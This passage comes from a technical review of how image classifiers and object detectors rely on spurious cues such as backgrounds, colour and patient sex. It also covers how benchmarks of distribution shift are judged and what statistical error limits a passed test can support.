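| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With ordinary training, the effusion network scored the same on the original and balanced sets, so a developer who had only those two sets might have concluded that the patient's sex made no difference. On the reversed set, its AUC fell below 0.5. A network that used only the patient's sex would have scored about 0.05 there, so this one used both the fluid and the patient's sex.

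Müller and Berens conclude that distance correlation combined with rebalancing gives the most consistent results. For the X-rays, however, rebalancing alone did almost as well. The difference of 0.01 on the reversed set is much smaller than the standard deviation across training runs, which was 0.04 to 0.05. The combination had a clearer advantage on the eye scans.

The methods differed more in how much information about patients' sex they left in the network. With ordinary training, a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the two disease numbers 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rebalancing reduced this to 67% and the combination to 54%. The rebalanced network still contained information about sex but seems to have made little use of it. This could matter if a hospital later retrained the final layer on its own skewed data, because the layer could start using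 that information again.

A developer with similar data could reasonably try rebalancing first and add a penalty only if the reversed test still showed a problem. Both approaches require recording the attribute for every training picture. The developer should also measure the correlation in the real training data, because the remedies often gave little benefit when the correlation was moderate. On the digits, they made no substantial difference until it rose above 85%, though on the X-rays several already helped at 70% to 85%.

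Dombrowski and colleagues point out that removing information about a patient, such as skin tone or sex, could make a diagnosis less accurate, because melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin and breast cancer is more common in women. This reason for keeping information doesn't apply to a 95% link that researchers created by selecting patients.

### Why detection is different

A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, but an object detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and label it. Nearly all of the frame may be background. A 20-by-20-pixel drone covers about 0.02% of a high-definition video frame, and the detector has to find it without reporting drones elsewhere in the frame.

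Researchers usually count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box by at least half:

overlap = area shared by both boxes ÷ total area they cover together

If a predicted box is the right size but too far left by 30% of its width, its overlap with the true box is 0.7 ÷ 1.3 = 0.54, and it counts as a correct detection. A 40% shift reduces the overlap to 0.43, which is too low to count. For a drone 20 pixels wide, the two shifts differ by only two pixels.

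Average precision (AP) combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct, as the confidence threshold varies. mAP is the mean AP over several classes. A misleading background can lower AP by making the detector miss an object, report one that isn't there or give one the wrong label. A low score alone does not show which error occurred. Cropping the image to the object, which helped some classifiers, isn't an option when the task is to find the object.

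An object's position can also become a shortcut. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, argue that this happens with Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes in which vehicles are mostly near the centre and pedestrians near the edges. If they are right, pedestrians in the middle of the road, who are the most important to detect, are an unusual case for the detector.

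### White trucks and buses

Li and colleagues tested a different shortcut, colour. They selected road pictures of buses and trucks and cropped them to the relevant area. They built four training sets in which 75%, 80%, 85% or 90% of the trucks were white, and also adjusted the colours of the buses. Their description of the buses is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that buses were mostly white too, so colour would not separate the two classes. They probably meant that buses became less often white as trucks became more often white.

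As the correlation rose from 75% to 90%, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on test pictures with the same bias, but the score for trucks fell by 21% on the original, unadjusted test pictures. The paper does not specify whether the 21% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. Percentage points are more likely, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 21.8 to 35.6 as an improvement of 13.8%.

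Scores on the two tests moved in opposite directions, so a developer who used only the biased test would have chosen the detector that relied most on colour. Developers can count how often each type of vehicle appears in each colour in the training data, then collect more of the rare combinations before deployment.

The developer should also find out what kind of error caused the drop. A detector that labels a white bus as a truck has still detected a large vehicle, which is much less dangerous than missing it. Scoring the same detections again with buses and trucks as one class would distinguish the two errors. If the drop disappeared, the detector was finding the vehicles and only mislabelling them.

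### Drones in front of trees

In *DrIFT*, Dadboud, Azad and colleagues (2024) measured how the background affects drone detection. Their dataset combines real video with simulated scenes, and each test frame has a map that marks sky, trees and ground. They assigned every drone and every detection to the background that fills most of its box, then calculated average precision (AP) separately for each background. A false detection against trees therefore lowers the AP for trees.

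They trained one detector on simulated drones and another on real ones, in both cases filmed from the ground in winter against the sky. The table gives AP in per cent:

| Training data | Test data | Sky | Trees | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, sky | Simulated, from the ground, winter | 67.1 | 0.2 | 54.7 |
| Real, sky | Real, from the ground, winter | 73.7 | 0.5 | 29.0 |
| Simulated, sky | Simulated, from the air, winter | 35.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
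| Simulated, sky | Simulated, from the air, autumn | 81.0 | 10.8 | 32.9 |
| Simulated, sky | Simulated, from the air, summer | 74.3 | 64.8 | 15.3 |

In the first two rows, only the background differs from the training data, and both detectors failed almost completely in front of trees. This could be a very strong effect of background shift, or drones may simply be hard to see against winter trees. Distinguishing these explanations would require a detector trained on labelled drones in front of trees, which would serve the same purpose as the second wheat model in WILDS.

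The detector trained on simulated drones against the sky scored 64.8% in front of summer trees, so it did not need the sky to recognise a drone. Bare branches may look more like the thin parts of a drone than leaves do, but the view and the drones' apparent size may also differ between these tests.

Dadboud and colleagues also trained a detector with additional unlabelled pictures of drones in front of trees, using a method designed to make the detector's uncertainty similar in old and new scenes. This raised the score for trees from 0.2% to 10.7%, while the score for sky fell from 67.1% to 62.1%.

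An airport considering either of the original detectors could decide from these results not to rely on it below the treeline in winter. It could, for example, point the camera at open sky or cover the area below the treeline with another kind of sensor. But the results don't show whether the detector lacks training or the drones are barely visible, so the airport couldn't yet decide whether to pay for more labelled pictures or a better camera.

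### Pedestrians

In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data rather than the test background. They used an image generator to create many different faces, applied them to one 3D model of a person, and placed the resulting pedestrians in simulated street scenes. They then trained seven copies of the same detector, YOLOv7, on different datasets, whose sources included two real driving collections, KITTI and BDD100K. Every copy started from random weights and used the same settings, so differences in the results should come mainly from the data.

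Mixing real and synthetic pictures reportedly made detection more robust than training on real pictures alone. A developer could use this result to decide whether to add synthetic scenes to the training data. It doesn't show whether the detector relies on the background, because the datasets differ in their streets, cameras and pedestrians all at once. It is also unclear whether the new faces caused the improvement. A face covers only a few pixels at normal driving distances, so the extra scenes may have mattered more.

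A researcher could use the same tools for a more direct test by rendering one person with the same pose, distance and lighting on the pavement, on a crossing and in the middle of a lane. If the detector missed the person more often in the lane, either the surroundings or the person's position in the frame would be responsible. Moving the camera with the person would keep that position fixed and show which. A developer who found such a gap could add scenes of people in traffic lanes to the training data, or delay using the detector on roads where people often walk in the lane.

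### Are inserted cues too crude?

A square on an X-ray is much simpler than a chest tube, which varies in shape and position and may be partly hidden. Hospitals also differ in many ways at once. Hermann and colleagues found that networks tend to rely more on cues that are easy to extract, so a test with a simple cue may exaggerate how much they rely on real ones. The X-ray results support this concern, since just moving the square around reduced the sensitivity gap at 75% correlation from 38.7 to 20.1 points. A remedy that works on squares might also fail on chest tubes.

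However, real cues can be just as crude. Müller and Berens describe a widely used set of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which nearly all the positive cases came from one source and the negative cases from other hospitals. Networks learned to use left-right markers, written annotations and patterns at the image border. This example also shows that a correlation of 95% or more can arise by accident when researchers combine data from several hospitals. Dombrowski and colleagues mention pneumonia models that relied on the marks left by portable X-ray machines.

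Subtle cues can mislead networks too. The deformation in SimBA is hard to see and matched the disease only 65% of the time, and a patient's sex is an attribute that no editor added. Crude editing is therefore unlikely to be the only reason networks rely on shortcuts. But these results don't show how much a particular network relies on chest tubes, so a gap measured with squares is a poor estimate of the gap in a hospital.

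A more serious limitation is that these tests usually study only the inserted cue. Müller and Berens warn that controlling one cue does not rule out others, and that a network may switch to another when the first stops working, as happened with UrbanCars. Good performance with inserted squares is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on tubes, cables or scanner marks. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a remedy in a hospital if it can't handle a known square.

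The road and drone tests avoid some of this problem by using real colours and real footage, but they give up some control. Researchers could get closer to having both by adding a realistic tube to an X-ray, or removing one, with an image generator. The difficulty is to change the tube and nothing else. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, distinguish three ways of making such edits:

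- A deterministic edit changes the chosen attribute and keeps all other recorded attributes fixed.
- An undirected edit also changes whatever usually goes with that attribute in the data.
- A causal edit also changes the attribute's effects, but not its causes.

Suppose a researcher edits the tube out of an X-ray of a collapsed lung. An undirected edit might make the lung look healthy too, because patients without tubes usually have healthy lungs. The network would then be right to report no collapse, but the test would count this as an error. A deterministic edit would leave the lung collapsed, and so would a causal edit, because the tube is a result of the collapse, not its cause.

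The generator can also introduce a new shortcut. In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish two-chamber from four-chamber ultrasound views of the heart. When all the two-chamber training pictures were real and all the four-chamber ones were generated, the network learned to tell real pictures from generated ones. Its accuracy was close to zero on generated two-chamber and real four-chamber pictures. The problem largely disappeared when each view had equal numbers of real and generated pictures. A researcher who edits tubes should therefore run every X-ray through the generator, even when the tube stays the same.

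## Whether the tests measure what they are meant to

Researchers often use controlled shift tests to choose between training methods, and developers then apply the winning method to their own data. This only works if the tests measure the same thing. If they do, a method that does well on one test should do fairly well on the others, but Bell and colleagues found that it often doesn't.

### When benchmarks disagree

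One comparison used the worst-group accuracies that Yang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 for 22 training methods. Methods that did well on Waterbirds were only somewhat more likely to do well on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which hair colour is linked to gender, and they tended to do worse than the other methods on NICO++. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

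Bell and colleagues showed that the methods' scores were well spread on both datasets, so their order was not mostly luck, as it would have been if every method had scored about 97%. The standard deviation was 6.2 points around a mean of 78.4% on Waterbirds, and 5.8 points around a mean of 37.8% on NICO++.

Luck may still have affected the NICO++ results for another reason, which is that the worst group may have contained only 15 pictures. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which match 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. Averaging three runs on a group of 15 pictures would produce scores like these. If the group was that small, one more right answer in one run would have raised a method's score by 2.2 points.

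Different papers may also use the name "NICO++" for different tests. Yadav and colleagues found that last-layer retraining did well on NICO++, and every method in their results scored at least 74.9% on the worst group. Those scores are so far above 38% that the two teams probably used different selections of pictures or different groups. The top method on Waterbirds also varies. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, it was LISA, which scored 87.0%.

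*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that some of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of shift. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the misleading cue is simple and its link to the label changes a lot, which suits methods that use group labels. DomainBed, a collection of datasets used to test models on unfamiliar kinds of images, has subtler shifts that involve many features.

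The amount of training data also matters. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 13 points below one that saw only grey versions when each had 500 training pictures, but only 3 points below it when each had 2,000. A remedy for the colour shortcut could therefore raise the score much less on the larger set.

### Three requirements for ranking methods

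Bell and colleagues propose three requirements that a benchmark should meet before anyone uses it to rank methods:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others, or there is nothing to fix.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

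They measure the first two as standard deviations, across groups for ordinary training and across methods for worst-group accuracy. For the third, they need a way to tell how similar two benchmarks are. They use a statistic called K, which measures how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) ÷ P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model) ]

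Both models have the same architecture, but the reweighted one was trained with more weight on rare groups. Suppose the ordinary model gives the right label a probability of 0.20 for a typical waterbird on land, and the reweighted model gives it 0.75. Averaged over pictures, K is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.20) = 1.32. If reweighting made no difference, K would be zero.

Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds in several ways to check that K behaves sensibly. K rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background, and also when they added noise to the birds, which made the background more useful by comparison. K fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. The noise did not change the number of pictures in each group, so a measure based only on those counts would have stayed the same.

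These are some of the results. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others falls as their K values move apart, so a higher number is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
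| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes. The two datasets are so alike that their results should agree closely, which is probably part of why they have the highest convergent validity in the table.

NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so reweighting made its worst group slightly harder to classify. The spurious correlation is probably not the main reason for the errors in that group, and the objects may just be hard to recognise. This makes the disagreement with Waterbirds less surprising, and it makes a poor result on NICO++ weak evidence against last-layer retraining as a remedy for background shortcuts.

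Bell and colleagues recommend that developers calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On six of the eight datasets they tried, this gave a higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO, the method with the best average over all the benchmarks. But it was 3.6 points worse on MetaShift, and the average gain was only about 0.3 points. The approach also requires group labels, so it can't help a developer who doesn't yet know what the shortcut is.

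### What the ImageNet-9 result means

The ImageNet-9 benchmark met none of the three requirements. This does not necessarily cast doubt on the background gap, which Xiao and colleagues measured on altered versions of the same pictures, because the two studies used the pictures differently.

Bell and colleagues describe their benchmark as the original version of ImageNet-9, in which objects keep their own backgrounds. It has no background labels, so methods that need group labels used the nine classes as groups. Group DRO, for example, would have concentrated on the hardest class rather than on objects with unusual backgrounds. The benchmark therefore can't show which method best reduces reliance on backgrounds.

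The best method scored 78.2% on the worst group, which is low for unaltered pictures. The ResNet-50 of Xiao and colleagues averaged 96.3% on those, so some of the test pictures may have had new backgrounds after all. Even so, Bell and colleagues did not measure the background gap, which is the difference between a single network's accuracy on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures. Their result is a reason not to rank remedies on this benchmark, but it does not affect the gaps of 6 to 22 points that Xiao and colleagues measured.

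### How large a shift has to be

Some tests can't expose a shortcut because the misleading correlation barely changes between training and test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many widely used benchmarks have this problem.

Suppose a classifier can tell cows from camels by their bodies, but is right only 80% of the time because many of the animals are far away. The background matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures. If the two cues fail independently, the background is right and the body is wrong in 19% of pictures (0.95 × 0.20), while the reverse happens in only 4% (0.05 × 0.80). The most accurate rule for pictures like the training ones is therefore to always follow the background.

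The table compares that rule with one that uses only the body, and with a mixed model that follows the background on a random half of the pictures and the body on the rest:

| Test pictures with the usual background | Body only | Mixed | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 80% | 87.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 42.5% | 5% |

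At a 90% match rate, the background is less reliable, but the model that ignores the animal still leads by 10 points. A researcher who ranked the three models on this test would choose the one that does worst where cows stand on sand. The order reverses only when the match rate falls below 80%, the accuracy of the body-only rule. If the animals were even harder to see and that rule were right only 60% of the time, the match rate would have to fall below 60%.

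Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make the same point about small shifts. They also ran a simulation in which an outcome depended on one causal feature and several non-causal ones:

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

The causal feature is x, the list of non-causal features is r, and a and b are fixed. One model was trained on all the features and another on x alone, both with s = 1. The model trained on all the features did better than the other when s stayed at 1 in the test, but worse when s changed to −1, which reversed the effect of the non-causal features.

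According to the 2024 workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test can be reliable without a full reversal if the misleading signal becomes weak enough compared with the noise. In the cow and camel example, a match rate of 50% meets this condition, because the background then carries no information about the animal.

Controlled shift datasets usually meet this condition by design. Waterbirds lowers the match rate from 95% to 50%, and the one-to-one tests in Spawrious lower it to zero. A smaller shift can also be useful. If the maker changed only how often each background appears, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% shows that the model relies on the background, even though it still ranks first.

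### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers take this as evidence that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice, because the models that do best on familiar data also do best on shifted data.

The cow and camel example shows why that conclusion may be wrong. Let r be the share of pictures on which a model follows the background, and m the percentage of test pictures with the usual background. Then, in percentage points:

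familiar accuracy = 80 + 15r

shifted accuracy = 80 + (m − 80)r

The points for different values of r lie on a line with slope (m − 80) ÷ 15. At a match rate of 90%, the slope is about 0.67, so the models that rely most on the background have the highest accuracy on both tests. At 50%, the slope is −2, so shifted accuracy falls two points for each point gained in familiar accuracy.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reliably reveal reliance on spurious correlations. They find that a test that meets these conditions should not show a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data. They call benchmarks that fail the conditions misspecified, and by this standard most leading benchmarks are. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the researchers examined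 datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that many of the commonly used image datasets were misspecified.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper led by Salaudeen, reports the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones across large numbers of models. Three datasets would fail the audit's criterion: Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures (0.89), chest X-rays from a new hospital system (0.86), and PACS (0.81), in which models are trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then tested on sketches.

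A rising line proves neither that models are free of shortcuts nor that a test is useless. Suppose every model follows the background on half the pictures and recognises bodies on the rest, with an accuracy between 60% and 90% depending on the model. If the background matches the label in 95% of familiar pictures and 50% of test pictures, accuracy ranges from 77.5% to 92.5% on the familiar pictures and from 55% to 70% on the test. The points lie on a perfect rising line, yet every model has lost 22.5 points because of the background. The line appears because the models differ in skill and not in how much they rely on the background, so it depends partly on which models the researchers include.

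A misspecified benchmark can still suit a system that will only be used where the link between background and label holds, such as a camera trap that never moves. Machlanski and colleagues give the example of predicting an illness from its symptoms, which don't cause the illness but can be a stable guide to it.

### Failures hidden in the average

Models that are more accurate on familiar pictures can also score higher on a shifted test set as a whole while doing worse on some of its pictures. Suppose two classifiers score 80% and 90% on familiar pictures, and the shifted test has 700 daytime pictures and 300 infrared ones. The first classifier gets 70% of the daytime pictures and 50% of the infrared pictures right, and the second gets 85% and 40%. The second scores higher overall, 71.5% to 64%, although it is 10 points worse on the infrared pictures.

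In these datasets, the two kinds of picture are known in advance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method that works without labels. It searches the shifted pictures for a subset of a chosen size on which models that are more accurate on familiar pictures tend to be less accurate. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted pictures each model classified correctly. The method gives each shifted picture a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy as negative as possible.

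A search like this through thousands of pictures could find a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers searched with one set of models and measured the correlation on other models. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Camelyon is a collection of tissue slides that may contain tumours, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

| Dataset | Pictures in the shifted test | Largest subset | Share of the test |
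|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Smaller subsets could have much stronger negative correlations. For the camera traps, a subset of up to 1,000 pictures had a correlation of −0.77, compared with 0.89 for the whole test. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out looked more like the training pictures, with bobcats centred and in daylight.

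The better models did consistently worse on 77% of the chest X-ray test, but the losses may have been small. A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how large it is. Accuracy on the whole test still rose with accuracy on familiar data, so the gains on the remaining 23% must have been more than three times as large, in percentage points, as the losses on the 77%.

Several checks suggest that these subsets are more than a product of the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified pictures had a correlation near zero. The pattern also held, though more weakly, when the researchers searched with some families of networks and tested on others. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would.

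It is less clear that spurious correlations are the cause. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong for it. The researchers argue that they have ruled out general difficulty, including random label noise, because the most misclassified pictures had a correlation near zero. But if nearly all models get a picture "wrong", their accuracy on it hardly varies, which alone brings the correlation close to zero. Mislabelled pictures that divide the models could still end up in the selected subset, especially in a task with only two answers.

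The evidence about what the selected pictures have in common is also mixed. For the X-rays, 68% of the selected patients had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all patients in the shifted test, a real but modest difference. The researchers also asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected pictures apart. One description for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers acknowledge that the results were inconsistent.

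OODSelect is a good way to find pictures worth examining, but a paired test would be needed to establish that the background caused the errors. Developers of medical systems have a strong reason to examine them, because the X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area.

The pattern did not appear in vision-language models that were not trained specifically on these datasets. On the selected subsets, their accuracy on familiar pictures correlated with their accuracy on shifted pictures at 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models trained on neither the familiar nor the shifted pictures, or on both if their web data included the datasets.

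### From artificial images to photographs

Developers want to know how a model behaves on photographs, but even a test with the right shift and suitable groups may use pasted, generated or rendered images. Networks may react to paste marks or a generator's mistakes, so a model may behave differently on artificial images than on photographs of the same conditions. This difference, called the synthetic-to-real gap, can distort the result.

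In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review research on this gap and note that researchers have studied synthetic images far more for training detectors than for testing them. Several studies in the review found that varied training images helped detectors more than realistic ones did. Variety exposes the detector to a wide range of conditions during training, and it doesn't matter much if some of them never occur in use. But a test meant to predict an error rate needs conditions that are about as frequent and as difficult as they will be in use.

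Synthetic images tend to vary less in fine texture than photographs. A network that uses texture to separate an animal from its surroundings might be less accurate on a rendered scene than on the real one, or more accurate if the real grass is more cluttered.

The review describes two studies about testing. In the first, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) used generative models to create test examples for groups with little real data and to simulate shifts that a system might plausibly encounter after release. This gave better estimates of performance for small groups and under shifts than the limited real test data did.

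Generated pictures can measure a classifier's accuracy better than real ones when real ones are scarce. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy on waterbirds on land is 80%, and a developer has only 13 real pictures of them. The 95% margin of error is about ±22 points. With 1,000 generated pictures, it shrinks to ±2.5 points, but the result may be biased because the generated birds are harder or easier to recognise than real ones. If that bias were 8 points, the generated test would still typically be closer to the true accuracy than a real test with fewer than about 25 pictures, but a larger real test would be better.

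The developer doesn't know the bias and needs real pictures to measure it. A generator may also have been trained on the same scarce data, which includes few waterbirds on land, so it may draw them badly.

In the second study, Hofmeijer and colleagues compared simulated and real tests of object detectors. They report that the simulated scenes reproduced many of the performance trends from the real tests. They add that any conclusion from a synthetic test depends on how faithful and representative the simulation is.

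### Agreement in ranking and in error rate

A simulation can reproduce trends and still give the wrong error rates. These invented results show the share of pedestrians that three detectors miss in real footage and in two simulators:

| Detector | Real footage | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| C | 6% | 30% | 3% |

Simulator 1 ranks the detectors correctly, but its error rates are five times too high. Simulator 2 has the correct average error rate, 4%, but reverses the ranking. A developer choosing between the detectors could rely on Simulator 1's ranking but not Simulator 2's. In a test of whether each detector misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians, A and B would wrongly fail on Simulator 1, and C would wrongly pass on Simulator 2.

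A test of background reliance depends on the difference in a model's accuracy between backgrounds. Dadboud and colleagues tested one drone detector on simulated footage and another on real footage under similar conditions, which allows a rough comparison. Both detectors did best when drones were in front of sky, worse in front of ground and worst in front of trees. The simulation therefore ranked the backgrounds in the same order as the real footage, but with only three backgrounds this would happen by chance one time in six.

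Changing the background from sky to ground lowered average precision by 12.4 points in simulation and by 44.7 points in real footage. An airport with only the simulated results would have known that trees were the worst background, but would have greatly underestimated the loss against ground. The two detectors were trained on different data, which may explain part of the gap. Testing a single detector on matched simulated and real scenes would show how much of the gap comes from the scenes themselves.

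Comparisons of training methods need the same caution. Yadav and colleagues compared four methods, which ranked in the same order on Waterbirds and on both sets of photographs, although some of the differences were too small to be meaningful. The ranking alone would not have shown how much less group DRO helped on the photographs.

A developer with some real footage can use it to correct a simulator's error rates, for example by dividing those of Simulator 1 by five. But that factor comes only from the conditions in the footage. If the footage is all from clear weather, the factor may be quite different in fog, and the developer may need the simulator to test in fog.

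## What a passed test certifies

When a classifier passes a controlled shift test, its developer can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on its error rate for each group, and then for any mixture of those groups. Applying that limit to real use requires further assumptions that the test can't check.

### An error limit for one group

Take a single group, such as cows on sand. If the classifier's true error rate on that group is p, the chance that it gets n independent pictures right without a single failure is

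(1 − p)^n

A classifier with an error rate of 1% has a 4.95% chance of classifying 299 test pictures without a failure, and a classifier with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. A developer who sees no failures in 299 pictures can therefore claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The same claim requires 473 pictures if there is one failure and 628 if there are two. The developer has to fix the number of pictures in advance, because adding more after each failure until the result looks good gives a bad classifier extra chances to pass.

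Stricter limits require many more pictures. Certifying an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 pictures without a failure, and certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. A 1% limit might be acceptable for sorting wildlife photographs, but a car that missed one pedestrian in 100 would be too dangerous.

The pictures also have to be independent draws from the group, and pasted pictures often aren't. Suppose a researcher makes 299 test pictures by pasting 13 cows onto 23 beaches. If the classifier's answer depends almost entirely on which cow it sees, the test amounts to 13 draws, and passing it supports only the claim that the error rate is below 21%. If the answer depends on the beach instead, there are 23 draws and the limit is 12%. Frames from one video have the same problem, and so do renderings of one elephant in a thousand scenes, because they vary the scene but not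 the elephant.

### A limit for any mixture of groups

Write e for a group's error rate and w for its share of the pictures in use. The overall error is then

overall error = sum over groups of w × e

The shares add up to 1, so the overall error is a weighted average and can't exceed the error of the worst group. In this invented example, the shares are those of the earlier cow and camel data, first as in training and then reversed:

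| Group | Error | Share as in training | Share when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 0.2% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Cows on sand | 0.8% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Camels on sand | 0.3% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Camels on grass | 0.9% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall error | | 0.28% | 0.82% |

The error would be at most 0.9% for any other mixture of these groups. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how often cows will stand on sand after release, which is the main practical value of a controlled shift test.

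If each of the four groups passes with 299 pictures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that all four error rates are below 1%. Testing several groups doesn't weaken this claim, because every group must pass and one with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of doing so. If the developer instead approved each group separately, about five of every 100 groups with an error rate of exactly 1% would be approved by luck.

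The calculation assumes that the kind of picture in each group stays the same after release, so that a cow on sand still looks like the cows on sand in the test. This assumption also defines a controlled shift. The maker of a dataset can enforce it, but nobody can enforce it on a real farm.

### What breaks the claim in real use

An unrecorded cue can become more or less common within a group. Suppose 98% of the test cows on sand wear yellow ear tags, and the classifier recognises all of those but misses 20% of cows without tags. Its error on the group is 0.4%, so it has about a 30% chance of getting all 299 pictures right. On a farm that doesn't use tags, its error would be 20%. Splitting the group by ear tag would restore the limit, but the developer would have to think of ear tags first. A hospital that grouped its X-rays by age and sex could overlook chest tubes in the same way. Stanford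 HAI warns that benchmarks without such a misleading cue inflate confidence in a model's robustness.

The limit also doesn't cover untested combinations of changes, even when the model has passed a test of each change separately. In UrbanCars, accuracy fell 69 points when the scene and the object were both unusual, far more than the sum of the drops when only one was.

If the test pictures are synthetic, the limit applies only to synthetic pictures, and measuring the synthetic-to-real gap requires real photographs. A developer with 149 independent photographs per group and no failures could claim an error rate below 2% from those photographs alone. Synthetic pictures are therefore most useful when the developer can measure the gap in some groups and has good reason to expect a similar gap in the rest. Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that some real-world variation may be inherently unpredictable,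 in which case no simulator could include it.

Finally, the developer may have tuned the model to the test. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true error of 1%, and releases one that passes. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Requiring 597 pictures without a failure would bring that chance back to about 5%. This correction works for versions the team built without seeing the test. If the team studied the failures and adjusted the training to remove them, the safest remedy is a set of pictures the team has never seen.

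### The cost of testing every combination

A vision system in real use has to handle more variation than two backgrounds. Suppose the makers of a pedestrian detector list six factors (background, weather, lighting, distance, posture and clothing) and divide each into five levels. That gives 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. Testing each combination on about 300 pictures would take roughly 4.7 million pictures. Rendering them at one per second would take 54 days on one machine, and photographing them at one per minute would take about 39 working years. A seventh factor with five levels would raise the total to about 23 million pictures.

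Requiring a perfect score would be impractical even with unlimited pictures. A detector would need an error rate of about one in 6.8 million to have an even chance of getting all 4.7 million pictures right, but the test only needs to show that the error rate in each combination is below 1%. So the test would have to allow a few failures in each combination, which requires still more pictures.

Testing on pictures drawn at random from the expected conditions of use requires fewer pictures. If the detector makes no errors on 299 of them, we can be 95% confident that its average error is at most 1%, however many combinations there are. But this limit may not hold if the mixture changes, because the test can miss rare combinations. One that makes up 0.5% of the pictures has a 22% chance of not appearing in the test at all, so the detector could always fail on it and still pass. If no combination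 becomes more than c times as common as it was under the expected conditions, the overall error still can't rise above c times its original value. In the cow and camel example, reversing the backgrounds makes cows on sand 19 times as common, so a 1% limit becomes a 19% limit.

Another way is to cover every pair of levels instead of every full combination. Fog then appears at least once with each kind of lighting, for example, and each kind of lighting with each posture. With six factors and five levels, a well-chosen set of 25 combinations covers all 375 pairs:

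| What the test covers | Combinations | Pictures at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of every factor | 5 | 1,500 |
| Every pair of levels | 25 | 7,500 |
| Every set of three levels | 125 | 37,500 |
| Every combination | 15,625 | 4,687,500 |

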